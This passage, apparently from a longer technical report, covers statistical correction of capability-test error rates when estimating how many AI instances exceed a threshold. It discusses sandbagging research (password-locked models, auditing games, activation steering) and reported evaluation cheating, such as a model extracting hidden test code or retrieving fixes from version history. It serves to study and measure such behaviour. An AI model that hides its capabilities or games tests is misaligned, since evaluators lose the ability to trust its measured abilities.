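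Four of the methods had coverage far below 95%, and each fell short of 95% throughout the middle half of the scenarios. Three of them, the Clopper–Pearson, Sterne and Blaker intervals, are exact methods for a simple proportion and treat the sensitivity and specificity as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own interval, is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error from the three-part formula. It allows for uncertain error rates but relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small samples and near 0 or 100%. All four produced shorter intervals than the two methods that worked, so an evaluator who chose the narrowest interval would usually choose one with poor coverage.

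Suppose that 15 of 1,000 instances test positive, and that the test detected 80 of 100 known positives and gave no false positives on 200 known negatives. The corrected share is 1.9%. Because the estimated specificity is 100%, the specificity part of the variance is zero, and Rogan and Gladen's interval runs from about 0.9% to 2.8%. This interval excludes zero, but it doesn't establish that any instances are capable. By the rule of three, the test may still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, which is enough to explain all 15 positives.

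The two methods that held up in the simulation both avoid this trap. Lang and Reiczigel's interval, from 2014, starts from the assumption that every value of the sensitivity and specificity is equally likely, and then updates both with the validation counts. The average of the updated distribution is the same as the proportion the evaluator would get after adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each validation group:

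- adjusted sensitivity = (true positives + 1) ÷ (known positives + 2)
- adjusted specificity = (true negatives + 1) ÷ (known negatives + 2)

A specificity of 200 out of 200 becomes 201 out of 202, or 99.5%, and its uncertainty is no longer zero. Using these adjusted rates and group sizes in the three-part formula is enough to change the conclusion in the example, because the interval becomes −0.3% to 2.8%, which includes zero. In the simulation, Lang and Reiczigel's interval covered the true share slightly more than 95% of the time.

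The Bayesian method drops the bell curve entirely. It treats the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity as three unknowns and describes how they produce the counts that the evaluator sees:

- positives in the survey ~ Binomial(instances surveyed, apparent share)

- true positives in validation ~ Binomial(known positives, sensitivity)
- true negatives in validation ~ Binomial(known negatives, specificity)

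A *binomial* count is the number of successes in a given number of independent trials with a given chance of success. The apparent share follows from the three unknowns by the usual equation. The evaluator must also supply a *prior*, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Flor and colleagues make every true share from 0 to 100% equally likely. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of the three unknowns, in proportion to how well each fits all the counts together. The true shares in those draws form the *posterior* distribution, and the shortest range that holds 95% of them is the interval. The interval includes uncertainty about the error rates because each draw has its own sensitivity and specificity.

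The Bayesian interval's coverage was close to 95% and more evenly spread around that value than the coverage of Lang and Reiczigel's interval. The Bayesian interval was also slightly shorter on average. Flor and colleagues therefore prefer it, but they consider the Rogan–Gladen estimate with Lang and Reiczigel's interval an acceptable alternative. Their simulation is weaker evidence of how the methods perform for rare capabilities. Only about 20 of the 1,000 scenarios would have had a true share of 2% or less, so a method could fail in those scenarios without much effect on the overall results.

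Even in a very large study, uncertainty about the test's error rates can be the main source of uncertainty in the corrected share. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, took a Spanish antibody survey of 61,075 people and assumed that 5% had tested positive. The survey team reported a sensitivity of 82.1% (interval 69.6% to 91.1%) and a specificity of 100% (interval 96.5% to 100%). If the central values are treated as exact, the corrected share is 6.1%, with an interval only about 0.4 percentage points wide because the sample is so large. But a specificity of 96.5% would lower the corrected share to 1.9%, and a sensitivity of 69.6% would raise it to 7.2%. Izbicki and colleagues calculated a Bayesian interval much wider than the Rogan–Gladen one, and they note that it includes values from very different stages of the epidemic.

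### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute over such an interval began in April 2020. Bendavid and colleagues recruited 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and tested them for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county in sex, ethnicity and postal code, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a death rate of 0.12% to 0.2% per infection, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with known outbreaks.

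The validation data were 399 negative results from 401 people known to be uninfected and 103 positive results from 122 people known to have been infected. With these data, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the raw 1.5% to 1.2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because there were only two false positives among the 401. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would account for all 50 positive results in the survey, and a test with that rate would give two or fewer false positives in 401 about 6% of the time.

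Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, fitted the Bayesian model above to these counts, with uniform priors on all three unknowns. Their 95% interval for the share infected was 0 to 1.8%, entirely below the published range. They chose the shortest interval because the more common central interval cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution, so it can never include zero, even when zero is among the most plausible values. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the same model in a notebook, *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, and got 0.09% to 1.8%. Whether an interval includes exactly zero can depend on small details of the computation, so a conclusion shouldn't rest on it.

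The second version of Bendavid and colleagues' paper used more validation data, from 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. The specificity studies had a combined 3,308 correct results out of 3,324. Pooling them as if they were a single study reduces the standard error to 0.3 points and gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.8%, which seems to establish that at least some residents had been infected.

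But the studies disagree. One found no false positives among 1,102 people, while another found four among 150. At the pooled rate, the first study should have found about five, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 200. The test's specificity evidently varied from study to study, so nobody could be sure which value applied in Santa Clara. Adding the counts together treats all 3,324 people as if they were tested at the same specificity, but each of the 13 studies may have had a different one, and possibly none matched Santa Clara's.

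Gelman and Carpenter replaced the pooled model with a *hierarchical* one, which gives each study its own specificity and sensitivity. It assumes that the specificities come from one bell curve and the sensitivities from another, and estimates the centre and width of each curve from the validation studies. It treats the Santa Clara survey as another study with no validation data of its own, whose specificity and sensitivity come from the same curves. The curves are on the *log-odds* scale, which stretches proportions near 0 and 100%, to keep the rates between those limits. The same structure could let error rates differ between groups of AI instances.

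The model needs a prior for the width of each curve, which determines how much the test can vary between sites. Gelman and Carpenter first used a loose prior, under which a test's sensitivity, typically 80%, could plausibly range from about 60% to 92% between sites, or even more widely. The interval for the share infected was then 0 to 16%, although only 1.5% tested positive. The upper end was so high because the three sensitivity studies gave 92%, 73% and 71%, and three results are too few to show how wide the curve is. The model therefore allowed a sensitivity as low as 6.5% in Santa Clara. If the sensitivity were 10% and there were no false positives, 1.5% positive results would mean that 15% had been infected.

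They then used a tighter prior, under which the sensitivity at a new site would probably lie between 78% and 87%. The interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%. The middle estimate was 1.6% under both priors, so the choice affected only the interval's width. When they tried a range of priors, 13 studies were enough to estimate how much the specificity varied, even with a loose prior, but they needed a fairly tight prior to rule out unrealistically low sensitivities.

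The interval shrinks from 16 points to 2 when the analyst changes a prior, so a sceptic could object that it is mostly a product of that prior. Gelman and Carpenter reply that any analysis of these data depends on such a prior, whether or not the analyst writes it down. Bendavid and colleagues had effectively assumed that the error rates did not vary between sites at all, which is the tightest prior possible. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that the tighter prior is right. That prior reflects a judgement that a test's sensitivity shouldn't vary much between sites, which is reasonable for a blood test but harder to defend for a capability test, where a different prompt or a missing tool can change the sensitivity drastically. An evaluator who can't defend the tighter prior needs more validation studies, or a validation study of the fleet itself.

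None of these intervals accounts for how people joined the survey. Participants volunteered, and Gelman and Carpenter warn that no statistical adjustment can fix that without strong assumptions. A model can at least adjust for known differences, such as age and postal code, by estimating the share in each subgroup and weighting the subgroups by their size in the county. The individual-level data are not public, so Gelman and Vehtari could only demonstrate the method on made-up assignments of the 50 positive results. Such adjustment can also bias the estimate. When Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, added personal characteristics one after another to a Bayesian model of antibody prevalence in an Australian city, the estimate kept falling. They attribute the bias to priors that constrained the added terms too weakly.

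### Instances that resemble one another

The formula for the survey part of the variance assumes that each instance is an independent draw. Copies fine-tuned on the same data or by the same owner tend to pass or fail together, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 unrelated instances. If the sample consists of 50 families of 20 copies and the correlation between results within a family is 0.1, the survey part is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as the formula gives, which is equivalent to testing only about 345 independent instances.

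A *bootstrap* can account for such families without a formula. The analyst repeatedly samples the data with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time, and sets the interval from the spread of the results. Edwards and colleagues note that, for a corrected share, the analyst must resample both the survey and the validation data.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies a bootstrap of this kind to the share of review comments that make the same criticism. The study covered 82 scientific papers, each with several reviews by people and by AI models. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of comments, and the researchers labelled 164 pairs by hand to measure its errors. Because comments on the same paper are related, the bootstrap resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs. It drew 10,000 resamples, varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty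 from the 164 labelled pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction.

For pairs with one human and one AI reviewer, the corrected share was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. The interval is wide despite the large number of pairs because the estimate of the judge's specificity came from only 94 of the labelled pairs. Under the three-part formula, uncertainty in the specificity alone gives an interval of about four percentage points on either side, nearly the whole published width. Labelling more dissimilar pairs would have narrowed the interval far more than judging additional papers. The same uncertainty mattered less where the true share was higher. For pairs of AI reviewers, the corrected share was 20.9%, with an interval from 16.2% to 25.4%.

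Redrawing validation data can fail in the same way as Rogan and Gladen's interval. If the test got all 200 known negatives right, every redrawn set of 200 also has a specificity of 100%, so the bootstrap includes no uncertainty about specificity. Drawing the error rates from the updated distributions that Lang and Reiczigel use avoids this.

### When correction increases the error

Correction removes a bias but adds variance, because it divides by J and uses estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Greiner and Gardner (2000), in *Application of diagnostic tests in veterinary epidemiologic studies*, make the general point that uncertainty in these two estimates often limits methods of adjusting for test errors. Correction is worthwhile if it lowers the *mean squared error*, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. The square root of the mean squared error is the typical size of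 the total error, in percentage points.

In the running example, false positives and false negatives cancel when the true share is 20%. The raw share is then unbiased, and with 1,000 instances its standard error is 1.3 points. The corrected share is also unbiased, but its standard error is 1.7 points if the evaluator knows the test's error rates exactly and 2.6 points if the evaluator estimates them from 100 known positives and 200 known negatives. In the second case, correction quadruples the mean squared error.

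| True share | Typical error of the raw share (points) | Typical error of the corrected share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

The raw share is closer to the truth, on average, than the corrected share when the true share is between about 11% and 30%. Better validation narrows that range, to roughly 15% to 25% with 1,000 known positives and 2,000 known negatives. A larger survey also favours correction, because it reduces the variance of both estimates but leaves the bias of the raw share unchanged. Estimators that use the labelled instances more efficiently can narrow the range further.

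A corrected estimate near the crossing point is some evidence that the true share is close to 20%. If the corrected share comes out at 20% with a standard error of 2.6 points, the raw share is probably the better single guess, but it still needs the interval from the corrected analysis because the crossing point depends on the same uncertain error rates. With 200 known negatives, specificities of 96.5% and 93.5% are each about one standard error from 95%, and they would put the crossing point at 15% and about 25%. An interval around the raw share that reflects only the 1,000 surveyed instances leaves out this uncertainty.

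## How are the error rates of a capability test measured?

Measuring a test's error rates requires instances whose true status is known, like the 100 known positives and 200 known negatives in the running example. Researchers who validated antibody tests could use blood from people whose infection history they knew. An evaluator of AI instances usually has no comparable set of instances, and often can't be certain whether a given instance is above the threshold.

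### The steps of a validation study

The evaluator first defines the capability threshold in enough detail that two people would classify the same instance the same way. For example, "solves at least half of 20 listed intrusion tasks, with standard hacking tools, ten attempts per task and up to a week of fine-tuning by specialists" is precise enough, while "can break into computer networks" is too vague.

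The evaluator then chooses a reference standard for determining each validation instance's status. It could be the fullest elicitation the budget allows, continued until the score stops rising, or a set of long, realistic tasks that experts grade by hand. Long tasks are scarce. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had only 14 software tasks that would take a person eight hours or more until a January revision of its test suite raised the number to 31. The reference standard should share as little as possible with the test being validated. If the same automatic grader marks both, the comparison can't reveal its mistakes.

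Next, the evaluator gathers instances on both sides of the threshold and runs the capability test on them exactly as in the survey, with the same prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and rule for runs that crash. Whoever scores the test should not know which instances are known positives, and whoever applies the reference standard should not see the test's results. For *Catching One in Five*, two reviewers checked a sample of the ordering agent's conversations using transcripts with the automatic judge's scores and verdicts removed.

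The last step is to count the correct verdicts in each group. The best size for each group depends on the expected true share, as the budget calculation in the previous section showed.

### Finding instances of known status

The most direct way to create a known positive is to fine-tune an instance until it has the skill, but the learned skill can be much narrower than the one the evaluator cares about. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models on a single transcript of a successful game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them scored close to 100%. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the transcript.

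Other known positives have a skill that they don't normally show. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, imitated *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do, by fine-tuning language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator can use the password to confirm that a model has the skill, then count how often a test detects it without the password. Greenblatt and Roger found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored the skill in full. They warned that this may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human.

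Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used such models in a blind exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their ability. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks, and Oak did so only on computer-security puzzles. The other three were benign, although the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it flagged Oak and all three benign models and cleared Cedar. As a test for hidden capability, the second team's investigation had a sensitivity of 1 in 2 and a specificity of 0 in 3.

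When the second team was also allowed to train the models, it caught Cedar, but it no longer flagged Oak and still flagged two of the benign models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Still, an evaluator could copy the design, because it hid each model's status from the testers and penalised false alarms as well as misses.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden skills without retraining. They recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They used the average difference between the two as a direction, then set the activations' position along that direction to its honest value at a few layers of the model. On 11 password-locked models with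 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy that the lock had suppressed. Adding random noise to the model, a method from earlier work, failed on all 11.

The technique needs some examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have for an instance in the fleet. It recovered only 44% of the gap in one locked model that another group had released, and an instance unlocked only that far could still fall short of the threshold. The direction also differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so success on one kind of hidden capability doesn't show how sensitive the test is to another. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for reasons of their own, in which case a sensitivity measured on locked models would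 be too high.

For known negatives, an evaluator can use a base model that lacks the skill, but should first test that the model lacks it. Taylor and colleagues gave their testers a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a trusted reference that was not hiding anything. It was generally weaker than the others, yet it scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, more than some much larger models. Removing a skill from a capable model is even riskier. Taylor and colleagues had to limit how far their benign models could fall below the originals, because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a skill rather than learned to hide it. Le and colleagues faced a similar problem with *circuit breaking*, training that diverts a model's internal processing away from a forbidden topic. Their method did not restore coherent answers, but that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

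The fourth source is a random sample of the fleet, with the reference standard applied to each instance drawn. These instances have the same fine-tuning, memory and tools as the ones in the survey, so they give the most relevant error rates. But if the true share is 2%, the evaluator would have to fully elicit about 5,000 instances to find 100 known positives. Known negatives are easier to find, since about 196 of every 200 random instances would be below the threshold. When capable instances are rare, it therefore makes sense to take the known negatives from the fleet and create most of the known positives by teaching or hiding skills.

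### Why capable instances fail

Weak elicitation is probably the largest cause of false negatives, and its effect can vary a great deal for a single model. On the computer-security puzzles, better prompting raised Oak's score by 8 percentage points, the password raised it by 13, and fine-tuning on one correct demonstration raised it by about 35. If the threshold lay between the prompted and fine-tuned scores, a validation study that used prompting as its reference standard would classify Oak differently from one that used fine-tuning.

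Too few attempts can also make a capable instance fail the test. If attempts are independent, an instance that solves a task on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 96% chance in 64. But more attempts also give incapable instances more chances to pass by luck. An instance that succeeds by accident on 0.5% of attempts has a 5% chance of passing in ten attempts and a 27% chance in 64. The evaluator therefore needs to choose the number of attempts before the validation study and use the same number in the survey.

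Deliberate underperformance can defeat a test even if the evaluator tries hard to elicit the skill. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to stop refusing requests, a method that had worked in some earlier studies. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. Training on one task also helped the model Cedar on others, but did nothing for the model Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Detecting the concealment directly is also difficult. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, that correctly flagged Cedar but raised false alarms over double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary in performance between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

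Finally, an instance may do the task correctly and still fail because the scoring is wrong.

### Faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project. The model sees the report and the code, and its solution must pass all of the tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the unfair ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

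OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
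- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Suppose the threshold is solving 75% of sound problems of this kind, and an instance tests positive if it scores at least 75% on the whole benchmark. If every instance fails the 82 faulty problems and the other 418 are sound, an instance that solves 85% of the sound problems scores only 71% and tests negative. An instance needs to solve about 90% of the sound problems to pass. Instances that solve between 75% and 90% of them are false negatives, so the test's sensitivity could be very low if most capable instances fall in that range. More attempts or a larger survey would not help, because all instances face the same faulty problems.

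OpenAI also found evidence of errors in the other direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. To see how common such leaks were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

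The leaks can hide the effect of the faults on the overall score. In the example above, the instance that solves 85% of the sound problems would score 77% and pass if it also remembered the answers to those 31. But an instance below the threshold that can work out only 70% of the sound problems would also score 77% and pass if it remembered the solutions to another 15%. A test with large errors of both kinds can therefore produce a plausible overall score.

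### Why incapable instances pass

A leaked task produces a false positive when the instance recalls or looks up an answer that it couldn't have worked out. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, researchers at the coding-tool company Cursor examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark meant to replace SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the public web. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

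The 14-point drop is much smaller than the 63% might suggest. About one in six of the original successes disappeared, so the model could apparently solve most of the retrieved problems without looking up the fix, or had already seen it in training. Treating every retrieved answer as a false positive would overstate the error. Restricting internet access may also have caused some honest failures, so the drop doesn't measure the error exactly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from version histories.

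Adapted instances can learn the answers in ways that checking the base model for leaks would miss. An owner may have fine-tuned one on documents that include the test tasks, or its memory may contain notes from an earlier run of the same test.

Lenient graders also let incapable instances pass. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had earlier recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers most often found tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions in 9.4% of the 731 problems, or about 69. A parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found this in 4.1%, or about 30, less than half the engineers' figure.

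### Scoring the cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR summarises results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures task length by how long skilled people take. The suite contains more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

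METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

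METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The last figure lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle one is very uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

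If the capability threshold were 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. The apparent share of identical copies above the threshold would then be 0% or 100%, depending only on the rule used.

Counting cheating as failure lowers sensitivity, because an instance that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success lowers specificity. To see the size of these effects, suppose a simpler test that gives each instance one attempt at one task. Capable instances solve it honestly 60% of the time, cheat 30% of the time and fail the rest. Incapable ones solve it honestly 2% of the time and also cheat 30% of the time. In a fleet with a true share of 2%, the rules give:

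| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 98% | 3.2% |
| Count as successes | 90% | 68% | 33.2% |
| Discard | 86% | 97% | 4.5% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true share of 2% from any of these rows if the validation study and the survey use the same scoring rule. If the validation study counts cheating as failure but the survey uses an automatic scorer that misses the cheating, the corrected share is 54%.

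The amount of cheating can also change between the two studies. METR believes that it depends on prompts and task wording. If 40% of instances in the fleet cheat instead of 30%, counting cheating as success gives a corrected share of about 18%, while counting it as failure gives 1.2%. When capable instances are rare, counting cheating as failure is therefore much safer, although it needs a validation study to correct for the lost sensitivity. Discarding cases of cheating still gives 2% here, but only because capable and incapable instances cheat equally often. Discarding works badly when cheating is concentrated in the hardest tasks, as METR's result suggests.

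A better solution is to close the loophole and run the attempt again. In its January revision, METR had already changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Evaluators should also consider whether the cheating is evidence of the capability. If the threshold concerns breaking into computers, an instance that breaks into the test environment has shown part of that capability.

### When the reference standard misses capability

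Everything so far assumes that the reference standard is right, but in practice it will often miss capable instances. The password did not bring out everything that Oak could do after fine-tuning on one demonstration. Human reviewers also miss things. The two who checked the ordering agent read the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. They disagreed on eight conversations, and seven of those contained a real defect that one reviewer had missed. The reviewer who flagged nine had therefore found at most nine of about 15 defective conversations.

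Suppose an evaluator validates the test from the running example on 1,000 instances, of which 200 are truly capable. The reference standard misses 50 of those 200, and its misses are unrelated to the test's. The evaluator records 150 known positives, of which 120 test positive, so the measured sensitivity is still 80%. But the 850 "known negatives" include the 50 capable instances that the reference missed, and the test flags 40 of those. With the 40 real false positives, that makes 80 positives among 850, so the measured specificity is 90.6% instead of 95%.

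The corrected share for this group would be 15%, below the true 20%, because the correction makes the capability test's estimate match the reference standard's count, including its mistakes. If the evaluator applies the same error rates to the fleet with a true share of 2%, the corrected share is −4.1%.

The error is harder to notice if the test and the reference miss the same instances. If the reference misses 50 of 200 capable instances, and the 40 that the test misses are all among those 50, then all 150 instances that the reference identifies as capable test positive. The test's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%. This could easily happen with hidden capabilities, which both a short test and a long one may miss.

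Heavier elicitation can cause the opposite error. Taylor and colleagues saw the scores of some benign models rise by 10 percentage points after training on a single demonstration. The training may have added some new skill as well as bringing out existing skill. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which favours lucky results. The threshold's definition should specify how much training is allowed, because that determines whether an instance that learns quickly counts as capable. If no available assessment can be treated as the truth, the evaluator needs the methods described later.

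### Checking only the positives

Applying full elicitation only to instances that test positive saves resources, but it measures the test's positive predictive value rather than its sensitivity or specificity. In the running example, an evaluator would check 65 of the 1,000 instances and find that 16 are capable, which gives a positive predictive value of about 25%. The evaluator would not check the four capable instances that tested negative, which are needed to calculate sensitivity, or the 931 incapable instances that tested negative, which are needed to calculate specificity. If the evaluator calculated both rates from the checked instances alone, the sensitivity would be 16 out of 16 and the specificity 0 out of 49.

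Epidemiologists call this *verification bias*. It occurs whenever a case's test result affects whether it receives the reference standard. Checking a random sample of the negatives helps if the evaluator weights each one to represent those left unchecked, so that if one in ten of the 935 negatives is checked, each counts as ten. However, there is about a two in three chance that the sample would include none of the four missed instances, and the sensitivity would then appear to be 100%. Finding one would put it at about 62%. A random sample of negatives is therefore an unreliable way to measure sensitivity when capable instances are rare, and known positives created for the purpose are more useful.

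OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar limitation. It covered only the 138 problems that o3 often failed, so its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It also provides little information about tests that accept wrong solutions, because problems with such tests would most likely be among the 362 that the model solved consistently, which nobody audited. The audit of SWE-bench Pro was broader because an automated filter checked every problem, but only the 286 it flagged were reviewed in detail. If one in ten of the other 445 were also faulty, OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken would rise by about six points.

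Checking every positive can still work well for estimating the share itself. The 16 confirmed instances are 1.6% of the sample, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives the true share of 2%. This estimate does not depend on specificity, provided that the reference standard never confirms an incapable instance. With the sensitivity estimated from 100 known positives, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary correction in the previous section. The evaluator would need to fully elicit 65 instances but would not need the 200 known negatives.

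### Errors per answer and errors per instance

Using the sensitivity of a single attempt instead of the sensitivity of the whole test can inflate the corrected share more than fourfold. False positives can make this error much worse.

Suppose that capable instances succeed on 15% of attempts and incapable ones on 0.5%, and that an instance tests positive if any of ten independent attempts succeeds. The chance that a capable instance succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. For an incapable one it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 5%. These are the error rates of the running example, and with the apparent share of 6.5% they give the right answer, 2%. An evaluator who used the rates per attempt instead would calculate:

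(0.065 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.15 + 0.995 − 1) = 41%

Converting one kind of rate to the other with this formula is also risky, because attempts by the same instance are rarely independent. If half the capable instances succeed on 30% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average is still 15%, but the sensitivity over ten attempts is only 49%. An evaluator should therefore measure the rates by running the full ten-attempt test on instances whose capability is already known.

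The effect of a grader's mistakes on the verdict for an instance also depends on the rule for combining its graded replies. The language model that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used to judge office assistants caught 98.9% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe ones. Suppose it grades 40 replies from each assistant and its mistakes are independent. If one flagged reply is enough to classify an assistant as unsafe, an assistant that never gives an unsafe reply has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, so the specificity for such assistants is almost zero. If at least half of the replies must be flagged, the same assistant will almost always pass, and the specificity is nearly 100%.

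Under the second rule, the test misclassifies assistants close to the threshold. The judge flags half of all replies when about 41% are really unsafe, so the test will usually wrongly classify assistants with a true rate between 41% and 50% as above the 50% threshold. Its specificity therefore depends on how many assistants in the fleet are in that range. A validation study whose known negatives are all completely safe assistants would miss these errors and give a specificity of nearly 100%.

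## Do the error rates hold for every instance?

As with the office assistants, any test that turns a graded ability into pass or fail is wrong most often for instances near the threshold. Its sensitivity and specificity are averages over a particular mix of instances, so they change with the mix.

### Instances near the threshold

Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and an instance passes if it solves 10 or more. The capability threshold is a true success rate of 50%, where the true success rate is the proportion of such tasks the instance would solve in the long run. An instance with a true rate of 20% solves about four tasks and would need extraordinary luck to reach 10. One with a true rate of 40% solves about eight, so a little luck is enough. If the results on different tasks are independent, the chances of passing are:

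| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 45% | 41% |
| 55% | 75% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

Consider two fleets of 1,000 instances, each with a true share of 10%. In fleet A, the 900 incapable instances have a success rate of 20% and the 100 capable ones have 80%. In fleet B, the rates are 40% and 60%.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
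| Sensitivity | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 75.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.997 | 0.628 |
| Apparent share | 10.2% | 30.7% |
| Corrected share, using fleet A's error rates | 10.0% | 30.6% |
| Corrected share, using fleet B's error rates | −22.8% | 10.0% |

An evaluator who validated the test on fleet A would conclude that it is almost perfect, then report that 31% of fleet B is capable, three times the true share. The result would not look suspicious, because 31% is a possible share. A larger survey and a larger validation study on fleet A would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

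Validation studies can easily resemble fleet A. If an evaluator trains models until they reliably have a skill to create known positives, and uses base models without the skill as known negatives, both groups are far from the threshold. The fleet may be full of instances in between, such as copies whose owners fine-tuned them on loosely related work. Drawing known negatives at random from the fleet avoids this problem for the negatives. For known positives, the evaluator can stop the training at several stages to get instances slightly above the threshold as well as far above it.

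The survey's raw scores can show the mismatch. In fleet A, only about 3% of instances would solve between 8 and 11 tasks, compared with about 51% in fleet B. If the survey scores cluster around the pass mark but the validation scores don't, the validation study's error rates probably don't apply to the survey.

More tasks also help. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 50, an instance with a true rate of 40% passes only 2.7% of the time, and fleet B's apparent share drops to 12.3%. But an instance with a true rate of 48% would still pass 38% of the time, so a longer test narrows the range of true rates where errors are frequent but doesn't eliminate it. Some methods use no pass mark and estimate the share from the scores.

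### Spectrum effects in medicine

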